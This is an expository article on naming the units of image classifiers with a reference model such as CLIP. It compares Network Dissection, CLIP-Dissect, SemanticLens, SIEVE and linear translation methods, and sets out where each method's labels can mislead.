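# Can one model's concepts validly explain the internals of another model?

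## Naming the parts of a network with the help of a second model

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a scene, by passing it through layers of simple calculations. Each layer produces a set of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Training determines what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, but they come without names. One aim of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, is to supply those names.

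A common way to name the parts of a network is to borrow the vocabulary of a second network that already links images to words. The network under study is called the target network, and the second is the reference model, usually CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. The borrowed names may only describe how the reference model sorts the same pictures, rather than describing the target network.

The parts to be named are called units. A unit is any part of the target network that gives one number per input, called its activation. It may be a single neuron or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of many neurons' outputs. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a unit is usually a channel, which is the set of one filter's responses at every position, often averaged into one number. VGG-16, an older, closely studied image classifier, has 512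 channels in its last convolutional layer alone.

Describing neurons in words lets people audit such a layer. When OpenAI researchers examined the neurons of CLIP itself, they found one that responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. They also found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, and another that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. An accuracy score would not reveal these associations. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) gives the broader motive that networks nobody can inspect are hard to justify in healthcare or the justice system.

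The OpenAI researchers worked largely by eye, studying the images that activate each neuron most. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that this does not scale to large networks. Researchers therefore began looking for an automatic method.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that serves as the starting point, which uses no reference model. The names come from people, through an image collection called Broden. It merges several older datasets in which annotators had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. (Textures and scenes apply to whole images, and software added the colour names.) Broden covers 1,197 concepts and serves as both the probing set, the inputs on which the method compares units with concepts, and the concept set, the list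 of words from which a label may come.

For each unit $k$ the method runs every image $x$ through the target network and records where in the image the unit responds, and how strongly. It then finds the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. Marking every pixel above that level gives a mask $M_k(x)$. The annotators' outline of concept $c$ gives another mask, $L_c(x)$. The score is the area the two masks share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the images:

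$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This ratio is the intersection over union. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest ratio.

The threshold is low enough that if the unit's mask and the concept's mask each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only eight, since 8/192 is about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable, which supports the comparison between networks more than it supports any single label. To test the labels, they asked paid raters whether a phrase described most of the image patches that excite a unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, another early classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In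 the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Both comparisons cover only units that people had already found interpretable.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name single units. They randomly rotated the last convolutional layer's activations, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The rotation destroys no information, and a network adjusted for it would classify exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned some concepts with individual units, so the names for those units are not arbitrary.

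### Why researchers replaced the annotators

Pixel-level annotation is slow. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that annotation and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with only 30 classes. Pixel-level labels are also less consistent than the phrase "ground truth" suggests. ADE20K, one of Broden's main sources, relied on a single expert annotator. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) asked the annotator to redo 61 images after six months, and only 82.4% of pixels got the same label. In one image, the same region was labeled "snow" the first time and "ground" the second. Two outside annotators disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of pixels, mostly because they left objects out.

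The fixed vocabulary was the other problem. If a unit responds to something that Broden does not contain, the right label is unavailable, and adding a concept means outlining it in many images. Zaigrajew and colleagues give an example from a system that starts with the class names of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The system first labeled one unit "pool table", but once it could propose its own words, "weightlifting" activated the unit more.

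The first step away from human labels was to have a model, rather than a person, outline the concepts in each image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a segmentation network, which assigns a concept to each pixel. This let them score units against 1,825 concepts. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, objected that people still had to annotate the segmentation network's training images, and that its vocabulary was still fixed. Their method labels units by matching activations to CLIP's scores, and it accepts any list of words and any set of unlabelled images.

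*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compared six labelling methods. The three with an open vocabulary all depended on a second model, either CLIP or a captioning network. The other three needed no second model but could only use a fixed set of words or logical combinations of them. Newer methods rely even more on other models. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model proposes labels, a CLIP model chooses among them, and SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, provides one of the three scores used to evaluate the result.

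### How CLIP produces a concept score

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each represents its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so an image and a sentence become points in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both networks on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

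Training works by matching. Take a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions (CLIP used 32,768 at a time), and scale every embedding to length 1. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of image $i$ and caption $j$ is then the product of their embeddings, multiplied number by number and summed. This is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. For each image it turns the similarities into probabilities over the captions in the batch:

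$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}/\tau}}$$

The penalty for image $i$ is $-\log p_{ii}$, which is large when the true caption gets a low probability. Training minimises the mean of this penalty over the batch, averaged with the corresponding mean for matching each caption to its image. Training also adjusts $\tau$, which ended at 1/100. At that value, a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.01 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

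After training, the same arithmetic gives a concept score for any word, without anyone annotating the picture. The score for "snow" is the cosine between the embedding of "a photo of snow" and the embedding of the picture. With this approach, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

The score depends on how the concept is worded. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points just by writing "A photo of a" before the class name. They also found that CLIP is weak at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car, so its scores for such concepts deserve little trust.

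CLIP's shared space also separates images from text, so a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" do not land close together. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the image embeddings and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions, with centres 0.82 apart in a space where every embedding has length 1. They named this the modality gap and traced it to the start of training. A network with random weights squeezes all its outputs into a narrow cone, and CLIP's two networks produce different cones. Training on matched pairs then keeps the cones apart.

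Almost all models of this kind still have the gap, according to *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026). The growing list of proposed causes includes temperature, the choice of false pairs, and an imbalance of information between pictures and captions (*One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, 2026). Training tolerates a gap because the formula above only compares captions with one another, so adding the same constant to every similarity changes nothing. Chowers and colleagues prove that under certain conditions training ends with a single gap vector perpendicular to the variation within both groups of embeddings. Such a gap adds the same amount to every squared image-to-text distance, which leaves the ranking of captions intact.

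The concept scores used to name units have no natural zero. A cosine of 0.25 for "snow" is meaningful only in comparison with the score for another image or another word, and does not mean that snow is a quarter present. Even these comparisons can be unreliable. Chowers and colleagues show a picture of a dog that CLIP classifies correctly when the choices begin with "a photo of a", but as a frog when they begin with "photograph of the".

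### Concept directions and concept bottleneck models

Some concepts don't match any single unit in a network, so researchers construct a concept direction, which points from inputs without the concept towards inputs with it in the target network's activation space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find this direction by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of, say, striped images from those of random images, then taking the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They warn that a randomly chosen set of images also yields a direction, so finding one does not by itself show that it represents a meaningful concept.

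A concept bottleneck model first predicts a value for each concept on a list that people chose, then predicts the answer from those values alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs. A radiologist can correct the value for "bone spur" and see the grade change. Training requires concept annotations for every image, which are expensive, so later versions use CLIP's image-concept similarities instead, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes. These similarities are surrogate labels, which are annotations that a model produces in place of a person.

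### Three links and three claims

Suppose a method gives a unit the label "snow" on the strength of CLIP's scores. The label then rests on a chain with three links:

- **Unit to reference score.** Across the probing set, the unit's activation rises and falls with CLIP's score for "snow".
- **Reference score to concept.** CLIP's score for "snow" tracks snow, and not white surfaces or ski clothing.
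- **Concept to the network's own computation.** Snow itself, and not something that tends to appear with it, is what the target network computes with.

Most labelling methods measure only how well a unit's activations match CLIP's scores for a concept. The same is true of methods that use a linear translation, a fitted map from the target network's embeddings into CLIP's space. A label can match well and still be wrong, even when CLIP makes no mistake. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so the images that activate the unit contain cats, CLIP correctly scores them as cats, and the unit gets the label "cat".

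How much of the chain has to hold depends on what we claim when we label a unit. The most modest claim is that the unit responds to the concept. Bau and colleagues used the segmentation network to label unit 150 in their VGG-16 scene classifier "airplane", with an intersection over union of only 9.0%. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, whose airplane labels don't come from that network. A simple cut-off on the unit's activation told airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, which is good evidence that the unit responds to airplanes.

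A different claim is that the concept can be read out of the network, meaning that a classifier fitted to the activations recovers it, even if no single unit carries it. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, but never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lies along a direction or in some more complex shape. A classifier may also recover a concept only partly. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of an ordinary bird classifier, they got 9.3% of the birds' attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for bottleneck models trained on those attributes.

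The strongest claim is that the network uses the concept, so that changing the unit changes the output in the way we would expect from the label. A unit can respond to a concept, or the concept can be read out successfully, without the network using it. Koh and colleagues point to networks that predict concepts and the final answer side by side from the same input. Editing the concept outputs of such a network doesn't change the answer, even if those outputs are perfectly accurate.

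Testing whether a network uses a unit requires intervening on it. Bau and colleagues forced units in the scene classifier to output zero and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four units that mattered most were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing those four out of 512 cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scene types barely changed. The network clearly relies on these units to recognise ski resorts. The experiment doesn't show that it uses them as detectors of snow or trees, because the labels came from the segmentation network and zeroing the units didn't change the snow or trees in the images.

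## Labelling a unit by matching its activations to CLIP's scores

CLIP-Dissect gives a unit the word whose CLIP scores best match the unit's activations. It needs a target network, a probing set of $N$ images and a concept set of $M$ words. Oikarinen and Weng usually used the 20,000 most common English words as the concept set. On their hardware, the method labelled five layers of the image classifier ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection needed more than four hours.

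### From scores to a label

The method starts with CLIP alone. If $I_i$ is CLIP's embedding of probing image $x_i$ and $T_m$ is its embedding of word $t_m$, the concept score is

$$P_{i,m}=I_i\cdot T_m$$

These scores form a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column per word. The same matrix works for every unit in every target network.

The next step uses only the target network. The method runs the same images through it and records unit $k$'s activation for each one. These $N$ numbers form the activation vector $q_k$.

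Finally, a similarity function compares $q_k$ with each column of $P$, and the unit gets the word whose column is most similar. Only this step compares CLIP's scores with the target network's activations, so the choice of function matters a lot. Oikarinen and Weng tried four similarity functions.

The simplest is the cosine between the activations and a word's column of scores:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\cos}(t_m,q_k)=\frac{P_{:,m}\cdot q_k}{\lVert P_{:,m}\rVert\,\lVert q_k\rVert}$$

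It performs badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit.

Rank reorder looks at order instead of size. It takes the unit's activations and deals them out again in the order of CLIP's scores, so that the image with the highest score for the word gets the highest activation, and so on down. If $q'_k$ is the rearranged list, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{rank}}(t_m,q_k)=-\lVert q'_k-q_k\rVert_p$$

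This is zero when the two orders agree and negative otherwise. Oikarinen and Weng set $p=3$ and used only the 5% of images that activate the unit most.

WPMI, short for weighted pointwise mutual information, also looks only at the top images, a set called $B_k$. It first turns each row of $P$ into probabilities over the candidate words, as CLIP's training does for captions, with a constant $a$ in place of $1/\tau$:

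$$p_{i,m}=\frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_{n}e^{aP_{i,n}}}$$

The similarity is then

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{WPMI}}=\sum_{x_i\in B_k}\log p_{i,m}-\lambda\log\bar p_m$$

The sum is high if the word is probable for every top image. The term after it penalizes words that would suit any unit. The method computes $\bar p_m$ by multiplying the word's probabilities over each unit's top images, then averaging these products over all units in the layer.

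SoftWPMI, which Oikarinen and Weng adopted, allows for doubt about which images belong in $B_k$. An image's probability of membership, $w_i$, falls in a straight line from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The sum becomes

$$\sum_{i}\log\bigl(1-w_i\,(1-p_{i,m})\bigr)$$

and the penalty changes in the same way. The practical effect is a floor. Under WPMI, one top image with a near-zero probability for "snow" can sink the word, however well the other images fit. Under SoftWPMI, the hundredth image can multiply the total by 0.03 at worst.

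### A worked example

Take a made-up unit, five images and three candidate words. The last three columns are the matrix $P$.

| Image | Activation | "snow" | "dog" | "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | 9 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Husky in snow | 8 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Dog on a lawn | 6 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Beach | 6 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Kitchen | 4 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

For WPMI, let $B_k$ be the top two images, with $a=10$ and $\lambda=1$. The probabilities of "snow" are 0.547 for the ski slope and 0.408 for the husky, and their product is 0.223. Suppose the layer has only one other unit, which responds most to the lawn and the beach. Its product for "snow" is 0.033, so the average of the two products is 0.128, and the WPMI of "snow" is $\log(0.223/0.128)\approx 0.55$. For each unit, SoftWPMI uses a membership of 0.998 for the top image and 0.97 for the second.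 The other unit's top image is the lawn.

| Similarity function | "snow" | "dog" | "outdoors" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.989 | 0.930 | 0.991 | outdoors |
| Rank reorder | 0 | −4.12 | −2.52 | snow |
| WPMI | 0.55 | −0.69 | −0.34 | snow |
| SoftWPMI | 0.55 | −0.72 | −0.30 | snow |

Cosine picks "outdoors" because the unit responds moderately to the lawn and the beach, and the scores for "outdoors" follow those moderate activations more closely than the scores for "snow" do. The other functions pick "snow", which fits the strongest responses. A SoftWPMI label therefore mainly describes what activates the unit most strongly.

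### Output units, where the right answer is known

A classifier's last layer has one unit per class, so each unit's correct label is its class name. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the class names as candidates and ImageNet's validation images as the probing set. SoftWPMI labelled 95.0% of units correctly, rank reorder 89.8%, WPMI 87.0% and cosine 15.9%.

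CLIP-Dissect compares its method with Network Dissection on a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Broden's vocabulary contains the names of 267 of the 365 Places365 classes. CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled 58.05% of the output units for those 267 classes, and Network Dissection 43.82%. Both methods used the same images and words, but only Network Dissection used the human annotations, so replacing annotators with CLIP did not lower accuracy on this task.

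Another experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures with no dogs or birds, as the probing set. CLIP-Dissect still found the correct breed for 46 of the 118 output units that detect dog breeds, and the correct species for 22 of the 59 that detect birds. It correctly labelled two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not do this because a concept that appears in no image always has an intersection over union of zero.

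The result counts in favour of matching, because matching can only work here if CLIP and the target network pick up some of the same partial resemblances, such as whatever a dolphin shares with a heron. But it also means CLIP-Dissect can label a unit "heron" when nobody has observed the unit responding to a heron. About 60% of the dog and bird units got a wrong label in this experiment, and the only way to tell which ones is to check the labels against the class names. A hidden unit, one in a middle layer, has no class name to check against. If it responds to grey curved shapes on blue, it could get the label "heron" from the same pictures, and that label would look just as specific as a correct one.

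### Why hidden units are harder

Output units are unusually easy to label because training pushes each one to respond to a single class. The class has a short name that can go on the list, and ImageNet's validation set holds 50 pictures of it. None of this is guaranteed for a hidden unit, which may respond to several unrelated things, to something no single word describes, or to nothing consistent. Oikarinen and Weng also chose their WPMI settings by how well they worked on ResNet-50's output units, so those settings may suit hidden units less well.

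For hidden units, two graders judged whether each label matched the ten images that activate the unit most. They graded 500 randomly chosen units, 50 from each of five layers in each of two networks. With "yes" counting 1, "maybe" 0.5 and "no" 0, the average was 0.655. The paper reports this as a good match for 65.5% of units, though part of the figure is half-credit for labels that were too generic or fitted only about half the images. The average was above 0.8 in the first layer of both networks, where units often respond to plain colours, and fell to 0.41 in one middle layer.

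In a larger study, paid raters gave CLIP-Dissect's labels an average of 3.57 on a five-point scale. This is clearly better than the 2.61 for labels drawn at random from the word list, but the difference is less than one point. The random labels scored higher than one would expect for nonsense, which suggests that raters are lenient.

In both studies, people saw only the top ten images, which are among the hundred that SoftWPMI used to choose the label. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely, the labels of their most interpretable units fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only loosely related to the label. Labels for colours fitted these images better than labels for objects did, partly because a probing set contains few pictures of any particular object. If a unit responds only to violins, for example, most of the images in its top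 5% will show something else because the set has so few violins.

A stricter check is to generate new pictures of the labelled concept and see whether the unit responds. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) did this for four layers of a ResNet-50 in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They used an image generator to make 40 pictures for each candidate word. They then scored each label by the unit's average activation on its pictures, scaled so that the worst word on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. With Broden's words as candidates, CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.490 in the last of the four layers, against 0.086 for random words. In the second layer, they did no better than random words (0.508 against 0.509).

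By this measure, CLIP-Dissect's labels for that second layer were no better than chance. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the word list doesn't suit early layers. If no word activates a unit much more than the others, any label will score near the middle of the scale. ImageNet's class names did somewhat better in the same layer, at 0.624 against 0.506. The quality of the labels also depends on the type of network. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how often a late-layer unit responds more strongly to a generated picture of its label than to an unrelated picture, where guessing gives 0.5. CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.87 to 0.90 on four ResNets but only 0.74 and 0.76 on two vision transformers, which split an image into tiles and can relate any tile to any other from the first layer.

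The target network's own weights provide some evidence for the hidden-unit labels. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng compared the labels of units in the second-to-last layer with the names of the classes those units feed into. Larger weights tended to connect units with more similar words, with a correlation of 0.12 over all two million weights and 0.26 over the largest 50,000. They also tried to guess the class of each input image from the label of the hidden unit that contributed most to the network's prediction. This worked for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 3.36% with Network Dissection's. A high figure would be surprising, because a unit that helps to recognise a class need not represent the class itself. Still, random labels would not produce this pattern, so many of the labels in that layer must be at least roughly right.

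### When no word fits

CLIP-Dissect gives a unit the best-scoring word on its list, even if none of the words fits well. If "snow" had been missing from the list in the worked example, CLIP-Dissect would have labelled the unit "outdoors". The unit's WPMI for "outdoors" would also have risen from −0.34 to 0.14, although the unit, the pictures and CLIP's scores stayed the same. This happens because the words' probabilities must sum to 1, so removing "snow" leaves a larger share for the other words.

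Real units show the same problem. In the first layer of ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found a unit labelled "zebra" that probably detects stripes and one labelled "underwater" that probably detects blue. A third responds to white backgrounds, which its label doesn't reflect. Another unit was labelled "music", though neither human annotators nor a rival method found a clear concept in it. A long word list also makes it more likely that some word will match a unit by chance.

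The obvious remedy is to reject labels with low similarity. Oikarinen and Weng used their graders' scores to set a cut-off for SoftWPMI. They chose 0.16, the lowest value at which the remaining labels averaged 0.75 with the graders. This keeps 69.7% of units in their ResNet-18, a smaller network trained on Places365, and 77.8% in their ResNet-50. The rejected labels still averaged 0.53, so the cut-off is far from cleanly separating good labels from bad ones.

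A cut-off of 0.16 also can't simply be reused in another study, because the similarity depends on the word list and the images. When Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled four vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect in *From Colors to Classes*, they therefore kept a unit's label only if its similarity was above the mean for its layer. These thresholds averaged between 0.17 and 0.21, depending on the model, and about 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer passed.

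This makes layers easy to compare, but it's a weak test of whether a label fits. Because the threshold is a mean, a large share of the labels in a layer would pass even if all of them were wrong. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold can hide real differences in how interpretable layers and models are. They still argue that unreliable labels don't explain why early layers contain fewer distinct concepts, because a similar number of units passes in every layer. But the threshold more or less guarantees that similarity, so the similarity can't support their argument. Their main finding, that early layers respond mostly to colours and later ones to objects and living things, is better supported, since they report that it also holds with a fixed threshold.

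### What other methods borrow

Other labelling methods differ mainly in what they bring in from outside the target network. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which uses descriptions written by people. For each of 20,000 units in seven networks, paid annotators described what the top image regions had in common, giving 60,000 descriptions. The researchers trained a captioning network on these, and it writes a phrase for a new unit based on the unit's 15 top images. As with WPMI, the phrase should be probable given these images and improbable for units in general.

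MILAN can describe things that a word list can't, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". But it depends on the new network resembling the seven that the annotators saw. On unfamiliar content, it has described brass instruments as noodle dishes or given generic descriptions like "similar color patterns".

Describe-and-Dissect, introduced by Bai, Iyer and colleagues in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), replaces the annotators with general-purpose models. BLIP captions each top image, and GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. Stable Diffusion then generates ten pictures of each candidate. The method selects a description based on how strongly the unit responds to those pictures and how closely they resemble the original top images according to CLIP. The description can therefore inherit errors from all four models,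 although testing the unit on new pictures gives some protection against mistakes by BLIP and GPT-3.5.

SemanticLens, by Dreyer and colleagues, is the method closest to CLIP-Dissect. It takes the images that most activate a unit, usually 30, crops each to the part that drives the unit, and averages the crops' CLIP embeddings. The average represents the unit as a point in CLIP's embedding space, where it can be compared with words, images or units from other networks. The unit's label is the word nearest to that point.

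Averaging embeddings uses nearly the same arithmetic as matching activations to $P$. If all embeddings have length 1, the word nearest to the average embedding is the word with the highest average score in $P$ over the top images. In the worked example, with the top two images and no cropping, the average scores are 0.29 for "snow", 0.235 for "outdoors" and 0.21 for "dog".

SemanticLens can also leave a unit without a label. It subtracts the unit's similarity to an empty prompt, one with no concept filled in, and in one analysis Dreyer and colleagues dropped every label whose remaining score was under 0.025. The subtraction is the same for all words, so it can affect whether the top-ranked word is kept but not which word ranks first. Leaving a unit unlabelled can be informative. Among the ResNet-50 units that matched none of their words, Dreyer and colleagues identified by eye one that responds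 to palm trees and one that responds to watermarks, both of which contributed to the network's recognition of oxen.

SIEVE, the method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is designed around the possibility that labelling fails. It first sets aside units without a clear preference, meaning those whose activation at the 99th percentile is less than about ten times their median. It then clusters the images that most activate each remaining unit and uses CLIP to propose two concepts for each cluster. An image generator draws each concept, and SIEVE discards concepts whose images too rarely push the unit into the top 1% of its usual range.

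| Method | What it borrows | Can it return no label? |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Human descriptions of other networks' units | No |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP's scores, a word list | Only with an added cut-off |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A captioning model, a language model, an image generator, CLIP | No |
| SemanticLens | CLIP's embeddings, a word list | Yes, if no word clearly beats an empty prompt |
| SIEVE | CLIP's scores, a word list, an image generator | Yes, if the unit has no clear preference or the generated pictures fail to excite it |

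Describe-and-Dissect can't withhold a label, and this can make its results misleading. Bai and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 that classifies satellite images of land, and 41.65% of the units in one late layer got labels related to fishing. Removing all of these units didn't change the accuracy for any class. The researchers conclude that the units are irrelevant to the task. It seems at least as likely that many of them don't detect fishing at all, and that the labelling models produced the same word for images with little in common.

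Which method labels best depends on the test. Bai and colleagues asked paid raters to judge four methods on the same ResNet-50 units. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15 out of 5, CLIP-Dissect 3.67, MILAN 3.21 and Network Dissection 3.14. However, raters can score a fluent description of ten pictures highly even if it doesn't name what activates the unit. When Zaigrajew and colleagues tested labels with generated pictures instead, CLIP-Dissect beat Describe-and-Dissect on all four ResNets, for example 0.90 to 0.77 on one ResNet-18. Describe-and-Dissect was ahead again on a measure based on correlation with the scores of SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP.

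Comparing labels with human descriptions isn't a conclusive test either. Hernandez and colleagues found that MILAN's labels match its annotators' descriptions better than Network Dissection's labels do. But Bai and colleagues found that labelling every unit "depictions" matches those descriptions better than any real method does. They attribute this to disagreement among the annotators, which favours vague words that aren't far from any annotator's description.

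In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, 86% of the pictures generated from SIEVE's labels strongly activated the unit, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. On output units, the two methods' labels were almost equally similar to the true class names (0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect), which is further evidence that output units reveal little about performance elsewhere. Part of SIEVE's lead in the hidden layer comes from a filter that discards labels scoring badly on the same measure Ji and colleagues report. Without the filter, SIEVE's figure was 73%, which is still a clear improvement but applies only to the units it selected for labelling.

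Bouanani and colleagues (2026) instead try to improve the choice of word. They pair each top image with a similar one that barely activates the unit, and subtract what the two have in common from the top image's CLIP embedding. For a unit whose top images nearly all show spiders on webs, this changed the label from "spider" to "spider web", and pictures of webs did activate the unit more strongly. The subtraction can also remove too much. One unit that SemanticLens had correctly labelled "elephant" became "elephant tree", the name of a plant, because the similar images showed other animals in the same habitat and subtracting the overlap removed the animal content. Halving the strength of the subtraction changed the label to "African elephant". CLIP supplies the similar images, the embeddings and the final ranking of words, so the label can't reflect a distinction that CLIP doesn't represent.

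## Translating one model's embeddings into another's

CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens label a target network one unit at a time. A linear translation instead maps the network's whole embedding of an image into CLIP's embedding space, where any phrase can serve as a concept. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as Text-to-Concept. It trains only one linear layer, so it leaves the target network unchanged and needs no concept annotations.

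### Fitting the map

Let $f(x)$ be the target network's embedding of image $x$, taken just before its final classifier, and let $I(x)$ be CLIP's embedding of the same image. If the target network is a ResNet-50, $f(x)$ has 2,048 numbers. $I(x)$ has 512. The translation is affine, meaning that it multiplies $f(x)$ by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Moayeri and colleagues choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ that bring the translated embeddings as close as possible to CLIP's, on average over $N$ images:

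$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W^{\top}f(x_i)+b-I(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

This amounts to 512 ordinary regressions, each predicting one of CLIP's numbers from all 2,048 of the ResNet's. The regressions use images from ImageNet's training set but not their class labels. Fitting the map doesn't take much data. When Moayeri and colleagues translated three networks into the space of a fourth (not CLIP), either a fifth of the training images or images from only a third of the classes were roughly enough for full accuracy.

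They measure the fit in two ways, both on held-out ImageNet images. The first is $R^2$, the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the translation predicts:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert W^{\top}f(x_i)+b-I(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert I(x_i)-\bar I\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar I$ is CLIP's average embedding. Across many pairs of models, $R^2$ was above 0.6.

The second measure, retained accuracy, is the accuracy of the other model's classifier on translated embeddings divided by its accuracy on that model's own embeddings. If CLIP's classifier were 70% accurate on CLIP's own embeddings and 63% accurate on translated ones, retained accuracy would be 90%. By this measure, embeddings from many kinds of network translate well into CLIP's, even though CLIP learned from different images and from text.

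### From a phrase to a score

To score images for "red food", Text-to-Concept inserts the phrase into several templates, such as "a bad photo of the red food", and averages CLIP's text embeddings of the resulting phrases. An image's concept score is the cosine similarity between this average and the image's translated embedding. After the translation has been fitted once, each new phrase requires only a few runs of CLIP's text network.

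Moayeri and colleagues first tested the scores by zero-shot classification, which assigns each image to the class whose name scores highest. Their target networks had about 25 million parameters and had trained only on ImageNet, while the CLIP model had about 80 million. On a task with 17 broad categories, such as salamander and turtle, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy, where guessing would give about 6%. On handwritten digits, most networks barely beat guessing. Most did better than CLIP at naming colours, but that test had only eleven plain patches, one per colour, so a single error changes the accuracy by nine points.

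A second test used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes, in which people had marked 28 attributes. Moayeri and colleagues scored the images for each attribute using translated ResNet-50 embeddings. The average AUROC was 0.8, which means that an image with the attribute scores higher than an image without it 80% of the time. Scores for parts of objects were nearly perfect, and scores for colours were the least reliable. The scores for parts are weak evidence that the translation captures the parts themselves, because parts correlate with classes. A score that detected only cars and trucks would predict "wheels" very well in this dataset.

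The researchers then used the 28 scores to build a concept bottleneck model with a linear final layer. It reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% of a linear classifier that used the human annotations. The bottleneck makes some errors easier to understand. For example, the model classified one truck as a ship, largely because of the image's score for "blue", which probably came from the sky. But the model's accuracy is weak evidence that the scores mean what their names suggest. The ResNet-50 had already learned to separate ImageNet's classes, so almost any 28 numbers computed from its embeddings might be enough to distinguish ten of them.

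The last test used the weight vectors in a classifier's final layer, which has one for each class. Moayeri and colleagues translated these vectors from three ImageNet classifiers into CLIP's space. They then turned each into a single word with ZeroCap, which uses a CLIP embedding to steer the language model GPT-2. Paid raters compared the word with pictures from the class. The researchers report that the method works in over 92% of cases, but this counts every word that the raters didn't call unrelated to the pictures. The word described the main object in only 60% to 71% of cases, depending on the classifier. One classifier's vector for "water tower" became "freeway", and its vector for "American alligator" became "Florida".

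### Why translation out of CLIP works less well

A map in the other direction, from CLIP to the target network, would turn the text embedding of "in a tree" directly into a concept direction for that network. Moayeri and colleagues found this less effective. Retained accuracy was also lower when they translated CLIP's image embeddings into other models' spaces.

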